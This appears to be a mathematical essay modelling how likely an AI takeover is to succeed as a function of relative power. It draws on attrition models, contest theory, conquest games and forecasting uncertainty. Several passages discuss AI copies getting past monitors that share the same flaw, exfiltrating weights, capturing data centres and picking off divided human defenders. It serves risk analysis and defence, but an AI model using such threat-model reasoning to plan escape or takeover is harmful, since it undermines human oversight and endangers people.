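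Feedback matters much more if the side that falls behind gives up. Hankin studies a variant where a fleet surrenders as soon as it is two ships behind. A fleet of n ships facing n − 1 then wins with probability (3n − 1)/(4n − 2), which is 76% for 10 ships against 9 and stays at about 75% for larger fleets. In a fight to the finish, 1,000 ships would beat 999 only about 52% of the time. But the surrender rule requires both sides to know accurately who is ahead, and in a takeover attempt they probably would not.

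These models predict far fewer upsets than one would expect in war. Nine units already beat three 99.9% of the time, which seems inconsistent with the military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's force. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the poor match between Lanchester models and recorded battles to random effects. Kearney and Martin's version does include randomness, but only the kind that averages out.

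### What counts as a separate unit

The square-root narrowing requires each unit's luck to be independent of the others'. In Kearney and Martin's race, every waiting time is drawn independently, so good and bad luck mostly cancel in a large force, but shocks that affect the whole force, such as a broken code or a bad plan, don't cancel.

MacKay asks whether a "unit" should be a soldier, a section or a company. The choice doesn't affect who wins in the deterministic equations, but it makes a large difference once chance is included. If 1,100 soldiers fight 1,000 and each falls separately, the larger army wins 99.99% of the time. If the soldiers live or die in companies of 100, the battle is 11 units against 10, and the larger army wins 65% of the time.

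Copies of one AI model could easily fail together, like soldiers in the same company. They have the same weights (the numbers that training produces), so a trick that fools one copy will probably fool others in the same position. They may also run on the same hardware. If operators can cut the power to a data centre with 1,000 copies in it, those copies count as close to one unit in an attrition model.

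Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how far the errors of a model's copies cancel on a task that involves no conflict. They asked 15 open-weight models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, to make rough estimates of quantities, and collected 2.5 million answers from teams of up to 30 copies. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and a remainder specific to the single answer. The remainders were independent, as the averaging argument requires, but the shared part made up about 91% of the variance in the typical model. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by only 1.7% compared with a single copy.

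A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent units. If N units share a fraction ρ of their variance, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.906, thirty copies are worth 1.1. However large N becomes, the result never exceeds 1/ρ, so even a modest correlation matters a great deal. If ρ were only 0.1, a thousand copies would be worth about ten independent units. As a rough guide, a battle between two such forces would have a transition width of about 2, as for ten units, instead of 1.07. An AI side weaker than its opponents would then win more often than the independent model predicts, and a stronger one would lose more often.

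Letting the copies debate didn't help. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that after three rounds, the answers within a team were 93% less spread out, but the shared error was essentially unchanged. Using different models helped somewhat, but answers from two different models still had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty such answers are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. A mixed force of the most capable systems may therefore be less varied than it looks.

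The 91% figure shouldn't be applied to a takeover attempt, because it comes from fairly small models with their reasoning modes switched off, and estimating a quantity is unlike fighting. The figure also describes how a model's average error varies from question to question, so it applies most directly when every copy attempts the same thing. If 1,000 copies all try the same way into the same network, they may all fail for the same reason. If they work on many unrelated tasks, a model that is unexpectedly bad at one may be unexpectedly good at another, so some of the shared error can cancel. The number of distinct tasks would then affect the steepness of the curve more than the number of copies would.

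The defenders' luck also matters, because θ depends on both V_F and V_G. If human operators use many copies of one model to watch for rebellion, an attacker that finds a way past one monitor may be able to get past them all. Adding copies would then do little to make the defence more reliable.

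## Conflicts fought as many battles

Attrition models follow a single fight down to its last unit, but most takeover scenarios involve several contests. An AI system has to get past its monitors, copy itself somewhere safe, gain money or allies, and keep governments from responding, and it could succeed or fail at each. The odds of takeover then depend on the odds of winning each contest and on the rule that combines the wins and losses into an outcome. Some rules make the odds of takeover rise much more steeply with relative power than the odds of winning a single battle do, while others mainly shift the rise to a different power ratio.

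### Winning most of the battles

Suppose the side that wins most of the battles wins the war, and the stronger side has a 55% chance of winning each battle, independently of the rest. Its chance of winning the war is 63% with 11 battles, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001.

If each battle follows the ratio form with m = 1, the transition width falls from 81 for a single battle to 4.6 when the war goes to whoever wins most of 11 battles, 1.66 for 101 battles and 1.18 for 1,001. Near even odds, a war of N battles is roughly 0.8√N times as decisive as one battle. The same square root appears in the attrition models, for the same reason.

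### The tug-of-war

Battles can also push a front line back and forth until one side has nowhere left to retreat. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses a model of this kind, although its conflict is political and has humans on both sides. A "pro-human movement" wants to restrict AI to uses that assist people, and an "AI replacement movement" wants no such restrictions. Each battle moves the line one step. The pro-human side loses the war if it is pushed back H steps from the starting point, and the other side loses if it is pushed back A steps.

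This is the old problem of two gamblers who bet one coin at a time until one of them is broke. If p is the AI side's chance of winning a battle and x is its odds, p/(1 − p), the pro-human side wins the war with probability

q = (1 − x^H) / (1 − x^(H+A))

or H/(H + A) when x is exactly 1. H and A are also the numbers of parts into which the two movements have split. Each part fights alone with its share of the movement's strength, so if r is the AI side's total strength divided by the pro-human side's,

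x = (rH/A)^m

In this model, a movement with more parts can therefore survive more defeats, but each part is weaker. Park and Tegmark prove that against a strong enough opponent the weakness matters more, so complete unity is best and the chance of winning falls towards zero as the parts multiply. If m = 1 and the AI side is four times as strong as the pro-human movement and split into ten parts, a united movement wins 60% of the time, a movement in two parts 39%, one in three parts 7.5%, and one in ten parts about one time in a million.

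However, a movement in four parts does better than a united one against an equally strong opponent in ten parts, by 97% to 90%. This happens because a united movement in the model loses everything with its first defeat, although uniting doesn't make real coalitions that fragile.

When both sides have n parts, the formula becomes much simpler. The odds in each battle are then x = r^m, and the denominator, 1 − x^(2n), equals (1 − x^n)(1 + x^n). The first factor cancels, which leaves the AI side with a chance of

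r^(nm) / (1 + r^(nm))

If each battle follows the ratio form with decisiveness m, the whole war follows the ratio form with decisiveness n times m. With m at 3, a side with 10% more power wins a single battle 57% of the time and a ten-step war (n = 10) 95% of the time. The transition width shrinks from 4.3 for the battle to 1.16 for the war.

Evenly matched sides that each start n steps from defeat fight n² battles on average, so decisiveness grows with the square root of the number of battles fought, as it does under majority rule. The steepening looks faster only when measured against n.

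Park and Tegmark also let the odds of winning a battle depend on whose ground it is fought on. Their equations imply that this greatly affects how steeply the odds of winning the war rise with relative power. If attackers have a very large advantage, the winner of the first battle nearly always wins the rest, and the war is only as decisive as a single battle. If defenders have a very large advantage, the line keeps returning to the middle, and a side can win only through a long run of victories against the odds. A small edge in power then counts in every battle of the run, and the war's decisiveness rises to (2n − 1) times m. With five steps each and m at 1, the transition width is 81 if attackers have a very large advantage, 2.4 if neither attackers nor defenders have one, and 1.6 if defenders do. The model leaves out any power the winner captures from the loser.

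The second half of the paper is about whether the parts of a movement would choose to unite. Each member must give something up to join, and any member can veto the union. A member agrees only if the rise in the chance of winning, multiplied by what victory is worth to it over time, exceeds what it gives up. Members who discount the future heavily or underestimate the harm refuse. Members also refuse if they think the opponent is unbeatable or harmless, because in either case they expect unity to change the odds very little. A steep success curve makes this problem worse, since unity then changes the odds only when the two sides are closely matched.

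As historical support, Park and Tegmark describe campaigns such as Napoleon's in Italy in 1796–97. He had 38,000 men against 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians, and he beat the two armies separately. Dividing the enemy worked in these cases, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it decides a war.

### Every front, or only one

In some conflicts, the attacker must win on all of n independent fronts rather than a majority. Its chance of success is then p^n, where p is its chance on each front. If a single breach is enough, its chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table compares these rules with the earlier ones, with m = 3 and the same power ratio on every front.

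| What the attacker needs | r for a 10% chance | r for an even chance | r for a 90% chance | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To win a single battle | 0.48 | 1 | 2.08 | 4.3 |
| To win most of 11 battles | 0.78 | 1 | 1.29 | 1.66 |
| To win a tug-of-war, ten steps each | 0.93 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| To win on all ten fronts | 1.57 | 2.41 | 4.55 | 2.9 |
| To win on at least one of ten fronts | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 2.9 |

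Splitting a conflict into ten fronts raises the power ratio needed for even odds by a factor of 2.4 if the attacker must win them all, and lowers it by the same factor if the attacker needs only one. More fronts also make the curve steeper, but only slightly. With a hundred fronts, an attacker that must win them all needs 5.2 times the defender's power for an even chance, yet the transition width is still 2.8, and further fronts barely reduce it. The curve is fairly gradual but centred on a high power ratio, so someone who observed only that weak attackers always fail might wrongly conclude that takeover has a sharp threshold.

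A takeover has to succeed on every front if any surviving centre of resistance could undo it. An AI side might need to neutralise several nuclear powers, hold the data centres and chip factories it depends on, and prevent anyone from cutting their electricity. In other conflicts, the attacker needs only one breach. A security team has to stop every attempt by an AI to copy its weights to an outside server, and an attacker with a sufficiently destructive weapon would need to release it only once.

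Many takeover stories combine a single breach with a chain of steps that must all succeed. An AI system that escapes must still complete further steps, much as in the multi-step hacking exercises that evaluators set for AI systems. If a plan has four steps with a 50% chance each, it works about 6% of the time. If the AI side can make 20 independent attempts at the whole chain, at least one succeeds 72% of the time. That calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't lead the defenders to close off the rest.

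### Choosing where to fight

So far, each side's forces on each front have been fixed. Real opponents choose how to divide their effort among the fronts, and that choice can matter more than how the odds combine across independent fronts.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analysed a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. They found that the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort. With many fronts, the defender's expected gain falls to zero, even if defence has an advantage on each.

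Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, give the full solution for the ratio form with m = 1. Suppose there are four targets, and success is worth 200 to the defender and 40 to the attacker. The defender puts 16.1 units on each target and the attacker 3.2. The defender holds any one target with probability 5/6, but must hold all four to win, which happens only 48% of the time. The attacker therefore wins slightly more than half the time while using a fifth as many units as the defender.

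With n fronts, the defender sometimes gives up when its prize is worth less than n − 1 times the attacker's. With 11 fronts and equal prizes, it gives up 90% of the time. People presumably value keeping control of the world very highly, so the equal-prize case probably understates how often they would fight.

In this equilibrium the attacker strikes every target. Kovenock and colleagues report that if each front instead goes to whoever commits more force, with no luck involved, the attacker strikes at most one target, chosen at random. The reason shows in an example where the defender covers ten fronts evenly and the attacker has a tenth of the defender's total power. Concentrating on one front gives the attacker a 50% chance of a breach whether m is 1 or 3, because its whole force equals the defender's force there. Spreading the attack across all ten gives a 61% chance of at least one breach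 if m is 1, but 1% if m is 3.

When each battle is fairly decisive, a side that can concentrate its strength on one of n fronts can shift the power ratio at which the odds are even by a factor of n. This also helps humans if the AI side has to win on every front. With ten fronts, humans could put all their strength into holding one refuge and keep at least an even chance until the AI side had ten times their total power, provided they could move their strength there and recover from that refuge alone.

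Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University. In the version without luck, students playing the attacker concentrated on one target, as predicted. In the version with m = 1, the theory predicted that they would attack all four targets, but they did so less than a quarter of the time, and more than half the time they attacked at most one. People seem to find it natural to attack a single target even when it isn't the best plan. An AI attacker might calculate better than the students did, so the experiment is weak evidence of how one would behave.

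Games with fixed budgets and several fronts are known as Colonel Blotto games. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces them to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921. In the standard version, the larger force wins each front, and each side tries to maximise the number or total value of the fronts it wins. Both sides generally have to randomise, because an opponent who can predict how a side will divide its forces can beat it by sending slightly more to the weakly held fronts. A network defender who always guards the same systems in the same way is vulnerable for this reason.

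### Choosing how hard to fight

Majority contests also change when the sides choose their total effort. In *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) studied simultaneous battles between two sides whose effort costs differ. If m is at most 2/(n + 1), each side spreads a fixed effort evenly over all n battles, and its odds in each depend only on the ratio of costs, so the simple majority calculation holds. But for 11 battles, this guarantee requires m to be at most 1/6, so luck almost entirely decides each battle.

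With more decisive battles, steady effort can exceed its expected return. Kuang and Lu (2026) show in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* where this begins under majority rule for m = 1 and equal costs. With six battles, the efforts that would balance each other amount to 15/32 of the prize for each side. With seven, they would amount to 35/64, more than the half that each side can expect to win, so either side would do better to withdraw. In equilibrium, both sides instead randomise how much effort they commit.

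If one side's costs are higher in this situation, it takes part with a probability equal to the lower cost divided by the higher. When it takes part, it draws its effort from the same distribution as its opponent. A side with twice its opponent's cost per unit of effort therefore stays out half the time, wins half of the contests it enters, and wins 25% overall. That figure is the same for seven battles and for 1,001. If both sides instead committed fixed efforts in a ratio of two to one, the weaker side would win 17% of the time over seven battles and almost never over 1,001.

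The chance of winning can therefore rise gradually with a side's underlying advantage even when the rule for turning effort into victory is sharp. Here a side's cost advantage must grow 25-fold to raise its chance of winning from 10% to 90%. The rise is gradual because the weaker side is usually passive but occasionally matches its opponent's effort. A weak AI side could do this only if it could raise that much force, which it could not if it were confined to a fixed amount of hardware.

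When battles come one after another, the side that falls behind may stop trying. Consider a best-of-three contest between equal sides, with m at 1 and a prize worth 1. If the score reaches one-all, each side spends 0.25 and expects a net gain of 0.25. After the first battle, the leader therefore has 0.75 at stake in the second (1 minus 0.25), while the other side has only 0.25. Effort is proportional to stakes here, so the leader wins the second battle 75% of the time and the whole contest 87.5% of the time. If both sides put the same effort into every battle, the leader would win the contest 75% of the time.

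Economists call this the discouragement effect. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that in a tug-of-war, a large enough lead makes victory almost certain, however far away the finish is. If each battle had even odds instead, a side 5 steps ahead that needed a lead of 100 would win only 52.5% of the time.

Discouragement gives early luck more influence, but it can also magnify a real advantage. If one side's effort costs half as much as the other side's, that side wins a single battle 67% of the time and a best-of-three with constant odds 74% of the time. When both sides adjust their efforts as the score changes, that side wins the best-of-three 86% of the time.

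The effect depends on early wins keeping their value. Deng and colleagues compare the tug-of-war with a contest that goes to the first side to win K battles in a row. One loss wipes out the leader's streak, so the side behind keeps trying, and when K is very large a short streak hardly changes the odds. Random resets also keep both sides fighting. If operators could regularly wipe their systems and rebuild them from trusted copies, they would create similar resets, because an AI side would lose the ground it had gained. The models also assume that the loser only misses the prize and wastes its effort. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work by Gelder in which a side that faces a severe penalty for losing may fight harder when it is behind, which probably better describes humans facing takeover.

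### Battles that share their luck

The steepening under majority rule and in the tug-of-war requires battles to be independent. Suppose that one side's chance per battle is still 55% on average, but that a hidden fact about the whole war, such as whether that side's communications are secure, makes it 65% in half of all wars and 45% in the other half. Over 11 battles, the side wins 61% of wars, compared with 63% if battles were independent. Over 1,001 battles, it wins 50% instead of 99.9%, because it wins nearly every war in which the hidden fact is favourable and loses nearly all the rest.

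Adding battles doesn't remove the common shock, just as adding copies of one model doesn't, so the shock limits how steep the curve can become. If the common shock alone would produce a ratio form with m = 3, the transition width stays at about 4.3 even after thousands of battles.

Under the all-fronts and one-breach rules, correlated luck across fronts mostly undoes the shift in the threshold. An attacker with an 80% chance on each of ten fronts wins them all 11% of the time if the fronts are independent, but 80% of the time if they are fully correlated. An attacker that needs only one breach and has a 5% chance on each of the ten fronts succeeds 40% of the time if they are independent and 5% of the time if they are fully correlated. Clark and Konrad's defender does so badly partly because their model assumes independent luck at each target.

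Defenders can create some of this correlation themselves. In *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026), a defender has to block every type of attack, and a single random draw sets how strongly it guards against all of them. It gains nothing from being strong against nine types if it is weak against the tenth. Correlated failures are different, because an attacker that has to win on every front can also use a flaw shared by all the defences to win on all of them together.

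## Early gains that add to the winner's power

In Park and Tegmark's tug-of-war, winning a battle moves the front line but doesn't make the winner stronger. Real winners often take something that helps them in the next fight, such as money, weapons or territory, so their gains compound. Compounding differs from the feedback within one battle under the square law, where the side that is ahead only suffers fewer losses. How much compounding steepens the success curve depends mostly on how much power changes hands in each round.

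### A contest over one unit at a time

Suppose two sides hold N units of power between them. In each round, the loser gives one unit to the winner, and the contest ends when one side holds all N. A side with i units wins the round with probability i/N, which is the ratio form with m = 1.

Let h(i) be that side's chance of final victory. After the next round it will have either i + 1 or i − 1 units, so

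h(i) = (i/N) × h(i + 1) + ((N − i)/N) × h(i − 1)

Write d(i) for h(i + 1) − h(i), the amount that one more unit adds to the chance of victory. Rearranging the equation gives

d(i) = d(i − 1) × (N − i)/i

Applying this repeatedly gives d(1) = d(0) × (N − 1), then d(2) = d(0) × (N − 1)(N − 2)/2, and so on. The multipliers are the binomial coefficients, which count the ways to get exactly i heads in N − 1 coin tosses. The chance of victory rises from 0 with no units to 1 with all of them, so the d's add up to 1. Since N − 1 tosses have 2^(N−1) possible sequences, d(0) must be 1/2^(N−1), and d(i) is the probability of exactly i heads. Adding up d(0) to d(i − 1) gives the result:

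h(i) = the probability that N − 1 fair coin tosses give at most i − 1 heads

A side that holds one of the four units has a 1/8 chance of winning, which is the chance that three coin tosses all come up tails. Direct calculation gives the same answer, because the side has to win the first round, with probability 1/4, and then has an even chance from a level position.

*Generalized Gambler's Ruin Problem* (2016), a paper on games where the odds depend on a player's current fortune, uses a general link between the chance of final victory and the long-run behaviour of a second random process that never ends. For this contest, the second process is a row of N − 1 imaginary coins that are turned over at random, one at a time.

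With N at 100, a side that starts with 55% of the power wins about 84% of the time, and a side that starts with 60% wins about 98% of the time. In a single all-or-nothing contest with m = 1, a side with 60% of the power wins only 60% of the time.

| Share of all power at stake in each round | Chance from a 10% share | Chance from a 60% share | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10% | 60% | 81 |
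| A tenth | 0.2% | 75% | about 5 |
| A hundredth | practically zero | 98% | 1.7 |

The curve is about as steep as the one for winning most of N battles, and mostly for the same reason. Capture improves the weaker side's chances. If a side started with 60 of the 100 units and its chance of winning each round stayed at 60%, it would lose less than once in ten billion contests. With capture, it loses about 2% of the time, because early bad luck takes away the power it needs to recover.

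### Swallowing rivals whole

A winner may also take everything its opponent has. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models a set of kingdoms whose rulers want as many resources as possible. A ruler can attack any neighbour, and the winner takes the loser's whole kingdom along with its borders. Each war therefore removes one kingdom, so n kingdoms can fight at most n − 1 wars.

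In this model, capture makes no difference to the odds if m is 1. A ruler with 60 units who attacks four rivals with 10 units each wins the first war with probability 60/70, the next with 70/80, then 80/90 and 90/100. The chance of winning all four is 60%, the same as in one war against all 40 units. The stronger side wins more often but also stakes more, and the two effects cancel. In the one-unit contest, both sides stake the same amount, so each round favours the stronger side.

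Fighting rivals one at a time makes a big difference unless m is close to 1. The table gives the attacker's chance of conquering everyone, assuming that its rivals don't attack it or each other.

| Decisiveness (m) | 60 units against 40 united | 60 units against four rivals of 10, in turn | 10 units against 90 united | 10 units against nine rivals of 10, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 29% | 25% | 2.4% |
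| 1 | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 69% | 93% | 1.2% | 30% |

The last column is the most worrying for defenders. With m at 2, an attacker with a tenth of all power has almost no chance against a united opponent but wins 30% of the time against divided ones. Most of the danger to the attacker comes early. If it wins its first three wars, it goes on to win everything 84% of the time. In the journal version of the paper, Dziubinski, Goyal and Minarsch (2021) describe the same pattern of slow and uncertain growth followed by rapid expansion, and find it consistent with the rise of the first Chinese empire.

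Dziubiński and colleagues also let the rulers decide when to fight. If m is above 1 and at least three rulers remain, even the poorest attacks as soon as it can, because waiting only means facing larger enemies. The wars stop when one ruler holds everything. If m is below 1, rulers do better by waiting, and peace can last as long as no ruler is so rich that others can't resist attacking.

When battles are very decisive, the attacker's prospects depend on whether it can find an order of attack in which it is always stronger than its next opponent. Its share of total power is a poor guide to this. A ruler with 10 units who gains the power of each defeated rival can find such an order against rivals with 9, 15, 30 and 60 units, despite starting with only 8% of the total. If the smallest rival had 11 units, no such order would exist. There is still a threshold, but its position depends on how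 the opposing power is divided among rivals, which a single power ratio leaves out.

### Power as an investment

One side can also pull ahead without capturing anything, because being behind weakens the motive to compete. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) treats power as an asset, such as weapons, connections or lobbying capacity, that players build through investment and that decays without upkeep. In each period the players compete for a new prize, which the winner consumes. Their chances of winning follow the difference form, extended to any number of players, and each additional unit of investment costs more than the last.

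One more unit of power then raises a player's chance of winning, p, at a rate of k × p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. Closely matched rivals therefore keep investing, while the discouragement effect can lead a player far behind to give up. Papazyan proves that only three kinds of outcome are stable:

- equality, with everyone at the maximum level of power or everyone at zero
- oligarchy, with several players at the maximum and the rest at zero
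- dictatorship, with one player holding all the power

The starting gap can decide which of these comes about, so the long-run outcome has a tipping point even though the odds in each conflict change smoothly with relative power. Suppose two players compete under the settings of one of Papazyan's simulations, where k is 4, power can't exceed 1, and investing carries an extra penalty for players with less than 0.5 units. If they start with 0.3 and 0.2 units, both grow to the maximum. If they start with 0.6 and 0.1, the weaker player has a 12% chance of winning each conflict at first, but it stops investing and its power decays to zero. The stronger player settles at about 0.6 units and wins 92% of the conflicts from then on.

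Equality also gets harder to sustain as the number of players grows. With the same settings, it stops being stable at 13 players, because each player's chance of winning is then too small to make maximum power worth maintaining. Dictatorships and small oligarchies can survive in groups of any size if nothing caps the leaders' power.

These results assume that players care mainly about the near future. If players are patient enough, the only stable outcome is equality at maximum power, because a temporary effort to catch up brings benefits that last indefinitely. Governments and AI systems that plan decades ahead might be closer to these patient players. But Papazyan notes that unequal outcomes become more likely if the winner of a conflict also gains power from it.

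A simulation in which the winner of a fight took what the loser had staked showed that fighting can be a poor way to accumulate resources. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 players on a grid, where each could cooperate with, exploit or fight its four neighbours. Fights followed the ratio form. Every player lost 10% of its resources each round, and players tended to copy richer neighbours.

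Fighters died out whenever m was above about 0.6, however much they staked. Only cooperation produced new wealth, so cooperators were richer on average, and decisive fights favoured the richer side. With m at 0.45, fighters survived alongside cooperators if they staked more than about 40% of their resources. Without the 10% loss, fighters took over completely across a wide range of settings, which left nobody to produce anything. The model concerns strategies that spread by imitation, so it applies only weakly to a single attacker seeking control, but its results do suggest that upkeep can stop early gains from compounding.

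### What slows the snowball

Hirshleifer (1991) observed in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contestants often gain on richer ones, although one would expect the strong to get stronger. He attributed this to the poorer side putting a larger share of its resources into fighting. The richer side gains ground only if conflict is decisive enough.

A simple model shows how much this can flatten the curve. Two sides divide their resources between production and fighting, and their fighting efforts determine who gets everything they produce. A side that expects to win has more to lose by neglecting production, so it limits how much it puts into fighting. When m is 1, both sides put the same amount into fighting as long as the poorer one has at least a quarter of all resources, so a side with 60% of the resources has only an even chance of winning. A side with 1% of the resources still wins 10%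 of the time. The transition width is almost 10,000, compared with 81 when both sides commit everything to fighting.

If each round of the one-unit contest followed these odds, a side starting with 60 of 100 units would win 66% of the time instead of 98%. The effect fades as conflict becomes more decisive. A side with a tenth of the resources wins 32% of the time if m is 1, 10% if m is 3, and 2% if m is 10.

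The paradox requires the richer side to hold back because it has better uses for its resources. People who don't yet take a threat seriously may hold back in this way, which would help weak attackers early on. People who knew they were fighting for control of the world would probably commit far more. *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups* (Hausken, 2012) also finds that the paradox needs fairly special conditions when groups compete both internally and with each other, and describes its opposite as more common.

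Overextension, by contrast, can leave a winner unwilling or unable to go on. In an extension of their model, Dziubiński and colleagues let war destroy part of the rulers' resources. A richer ruler then attacks a poorer one only if the gap in resources is neither too small nor too large. Suppose m is 2 and a war destroys a tenth of what both sides have. The richer ruler gains by attacking only if it has between 1.3 and 7.7 times its opponent's resources. Below that range it is too likely to lose, and above it the prize is worth less than the damage. If war destroys more than about 17%, the richer ruler never gains by attacking. Small states can therefore survive as buffers between large ones. However, this restraint applies to rulers who fight for resources, and an AI system that needed to remove every possible threat might accept the loss.

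Third parties can make the largest difference because they change the power ratio. Dziubiński and colleagues also study defensive alliances, whose members pool their resources when anyone attacks one of them. In the earlier example with m = 2, an alliance of all nine rivals cuts the weak attacker's chance from 30% to 1.2%. Outsiders may also help the losing side gradually, as they notice who is winning. If their help exactly offsets each captured unit, so that both sides are equally likely to win every round, a side with 60 of 100 units wins 60% of the time, just as in one all-or-nothing contest. If outsiders send still more help, the side that is ahead tends to lose its lead, and the contest may go on almost indefinitely. If people instead desert to whichever side is winning, that side's advantage grows faster.

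### How many rounds a takeover would have

A takeover by a single surprise attack would have one round, so compounding would not steepen its success curve. A slow struggle over data centres, money and institutions might have hundreds of rounds, and even a modest lead could then be decisive. In the one-unit contest, though, a side that starts with 60 of 100 units needs about 80 rounds to win with average luck. If each round took a week, outsiders would have about a year and a half to react.

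The two sides would also want different numbers of rounds. With m at 1, an AI side with 10% of all power has a 10% chance of winning overall if it can force one all-or-nothing contest, but almost no chance if each round is for only a hundredth of the total power. Humans would therefore benefit from keeping the stakes of each confrontation small while they are ahead, for example by ensuring that no single breach gives access to much computing power. If the AI side held most of the power, it would benefit from many small rounds instead.

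If an AI system captures a data centre and runs copies of itself there, it gains power that its opponents lose, whereas running copies on hardware it has bought or built takes nothing directly from them. Starting from equal power, capturing 1% of the total raises r by about 4%, while adding the same amount of new power raises it by only 2%. But buying or building hardware requires no battle, so an AI side could raise its odds considerably before the first round that anyone recognises as a fight.

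## Uncertainty about who is stronger

The formulas so far take the power ratio r as given, but nobody would know it exactly before a takeover attempt. The AI side could be running copies on hardware that no one has traced, and it is hard to weigh skill at hacking against control of the electricity supply. Even if takeover has a sharp threshold in r, anyone with only a rough estimate of r will assign odds that rise gradually with that estimate.

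### A threshold seen through a rough estimate

Suppose takeover has a sharp threshold at a power ratio of r*. A forecaster has an estimate of r, and the error in its natural logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An attempt succeeds if the true ln r is above ln r*, so the forecaster should put the chance of success at

p = Φ((ln r − ln r*)/σ)

where r now stands for the estimate and Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the attrition models.

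If the estimate is accurate to within a factor of two, σ is ln 2, or 0.69, and the true ratio has about a two-in-three chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The forecast is then 10% when the estimate is 0.41 times r*, 50% when it equals r*, and 90% when it is 2.43 times r*. Raising the forecast from 10% to 90% therefore takes a 5.9-fold increase in the estimate, the same as for a ratio form with m at about 2.5.

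| Estimate of r good to a factor of | σ | Apparent transition width | Decisiveness (m) with the same width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 17 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 366 | 0.7 |

The forecaster is probably also unsure where the threshold r* is, since no one has observed a takeover. The variances of independent errors add, so if the estimate of r is accurate to a factor of two and the estimate of r* to a factor of three, the apparent width is 28.

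Suppose an AI side's estimated power is a tenth of what it needs to win, and the combined error is a factor of two. The forecast chance that it wins is then about 1 in 2,200, which is the chance that the estimate is too low by a factor of ten or more. An attacker whose actual power was that far below the threshold would never win in this model. The forecast is probably too low, because the forecaster may have measured the wrong thing entirely. If there is a 2% chance of that, and the AI side is then as likely as not to be above the threshold, this adds 1 percentage point to the forecast.

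### Ignorance and chance

A coin that has landed under someone's hand has a 50% chance of being heads for anyone who hasn't looked, and so does a coin still in the air, although only the first result is already fixed. Similarly, a forecast in which the odds of AI takeover rise smoothly with relative power can come from not knowing an outcome that is already fixed or from an outcome that is still open.

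The shape of the curve can't show whether smooth odds come from luck or from the contestants' lack of information. In the derivations that Jia and colleagues review, luck enters each side's performance. *Foundations for Contest Success Functions* (Corchón and Dahm, 2008) derives the same formulas without any luck in the decision. One person awards a prize to one of two contestants and has a hidden leaning t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. This person values side 1's case at (1 − t) × C1 and side 2's at t × C2, and picks the higher. Side 1 therefore wins if t is below C1/(C1 + C2), so that is also its probability of winning, which is the ratio form with m = 1. The contestants face smooth odds only because they don't know t.

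Corchón and Dahm prove that nearly any smooth success function for two sides could arise in this way. For takeover, t might be a general's loyalty or the reliability of an emergency switch. An attacker that doesn't know t and makes half the defender's effort would put its chances at one in three, but if t is in fact 0.5, it is certain to lose.

Real chance in a large conflict comes mostly from shocks that affect many units at once, since independent luck averages out. Surprise, for example, can disable a whole defence, and a leader's decision can have a similarly broad effect. If a president has ten minutes to decide whether to shut down a country's data centres, the outcome may depend on one tired person's choice.

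Suppose a common shock typically changes the power ratio by a factor of 1.3 in either direction, on top of the independent luck of a battle under the square law. The transition width is then about 2.6 with ten units a side and 2.0 with a hundred. Adding more units never brings it below 1.96.

A flaw shared by all copies of a model is a common shock, and uncertainty about it can reflect either chance or ignorance, depending on when one asks. Before training, chance may determine whether the model will have the flaw. After training, either every copy has it or none does, and not knowing which doesn't make the outcome vary. For someone deciding what to do about a particular system, the uncertainty counts as chance only if a second attempt at the same power ratio could end differently.

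### Trying again

If a threshold decides the outcome and the odds look smooth only because of ignorance, a second attempt at the same power ratio will have the same result as the first. If the odds reflect luck that varies between attempts, a failed attacker may have been unlucky. The figures in the table are based on a 10% forecast and the assumption that neither side learns or grows between attempts. In the middle row, ignorance and luck have equal variances.

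| Where the 10% comes from | Chance on the second attempt, after one failure | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance alone | 0% | 10% |
| Ignorance and fresh luck equally | 7.5% | 40% |
| Fresh luck alone | 10% | 65% |

The earlier figure of 40% for ten attempts at 5% each therefore holds only if the outcome of each attempt is a matter of chance and independent of the others. If the 5% only reflects doubt about where the threshold is, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is still 5%. The same applies to ten equally powerful systems from ten different companies if the doubt is about a threshold they all share, because either all ten could take over or none could.

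Common shocks differ in how long they last. A leader may decide differently next time, but a shared flaw lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model. Ten attempts by copies of one flawed model may therefore amount to one attempt, even if the flaw arose by chance.

A failed attempt also gives little reassurance about stronger systems. Suppose the estimated power ratio is half of r* and the estimate is accurate to a factor of two, so the forecast is 16%. The attempt fails, which under pure ignorance means the true ratio was below the threshold. If the AI side then doubles its relative power, the forecast rises to 41%, compared with 50% if the failure had not been observed.

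### Who knows the power ratio

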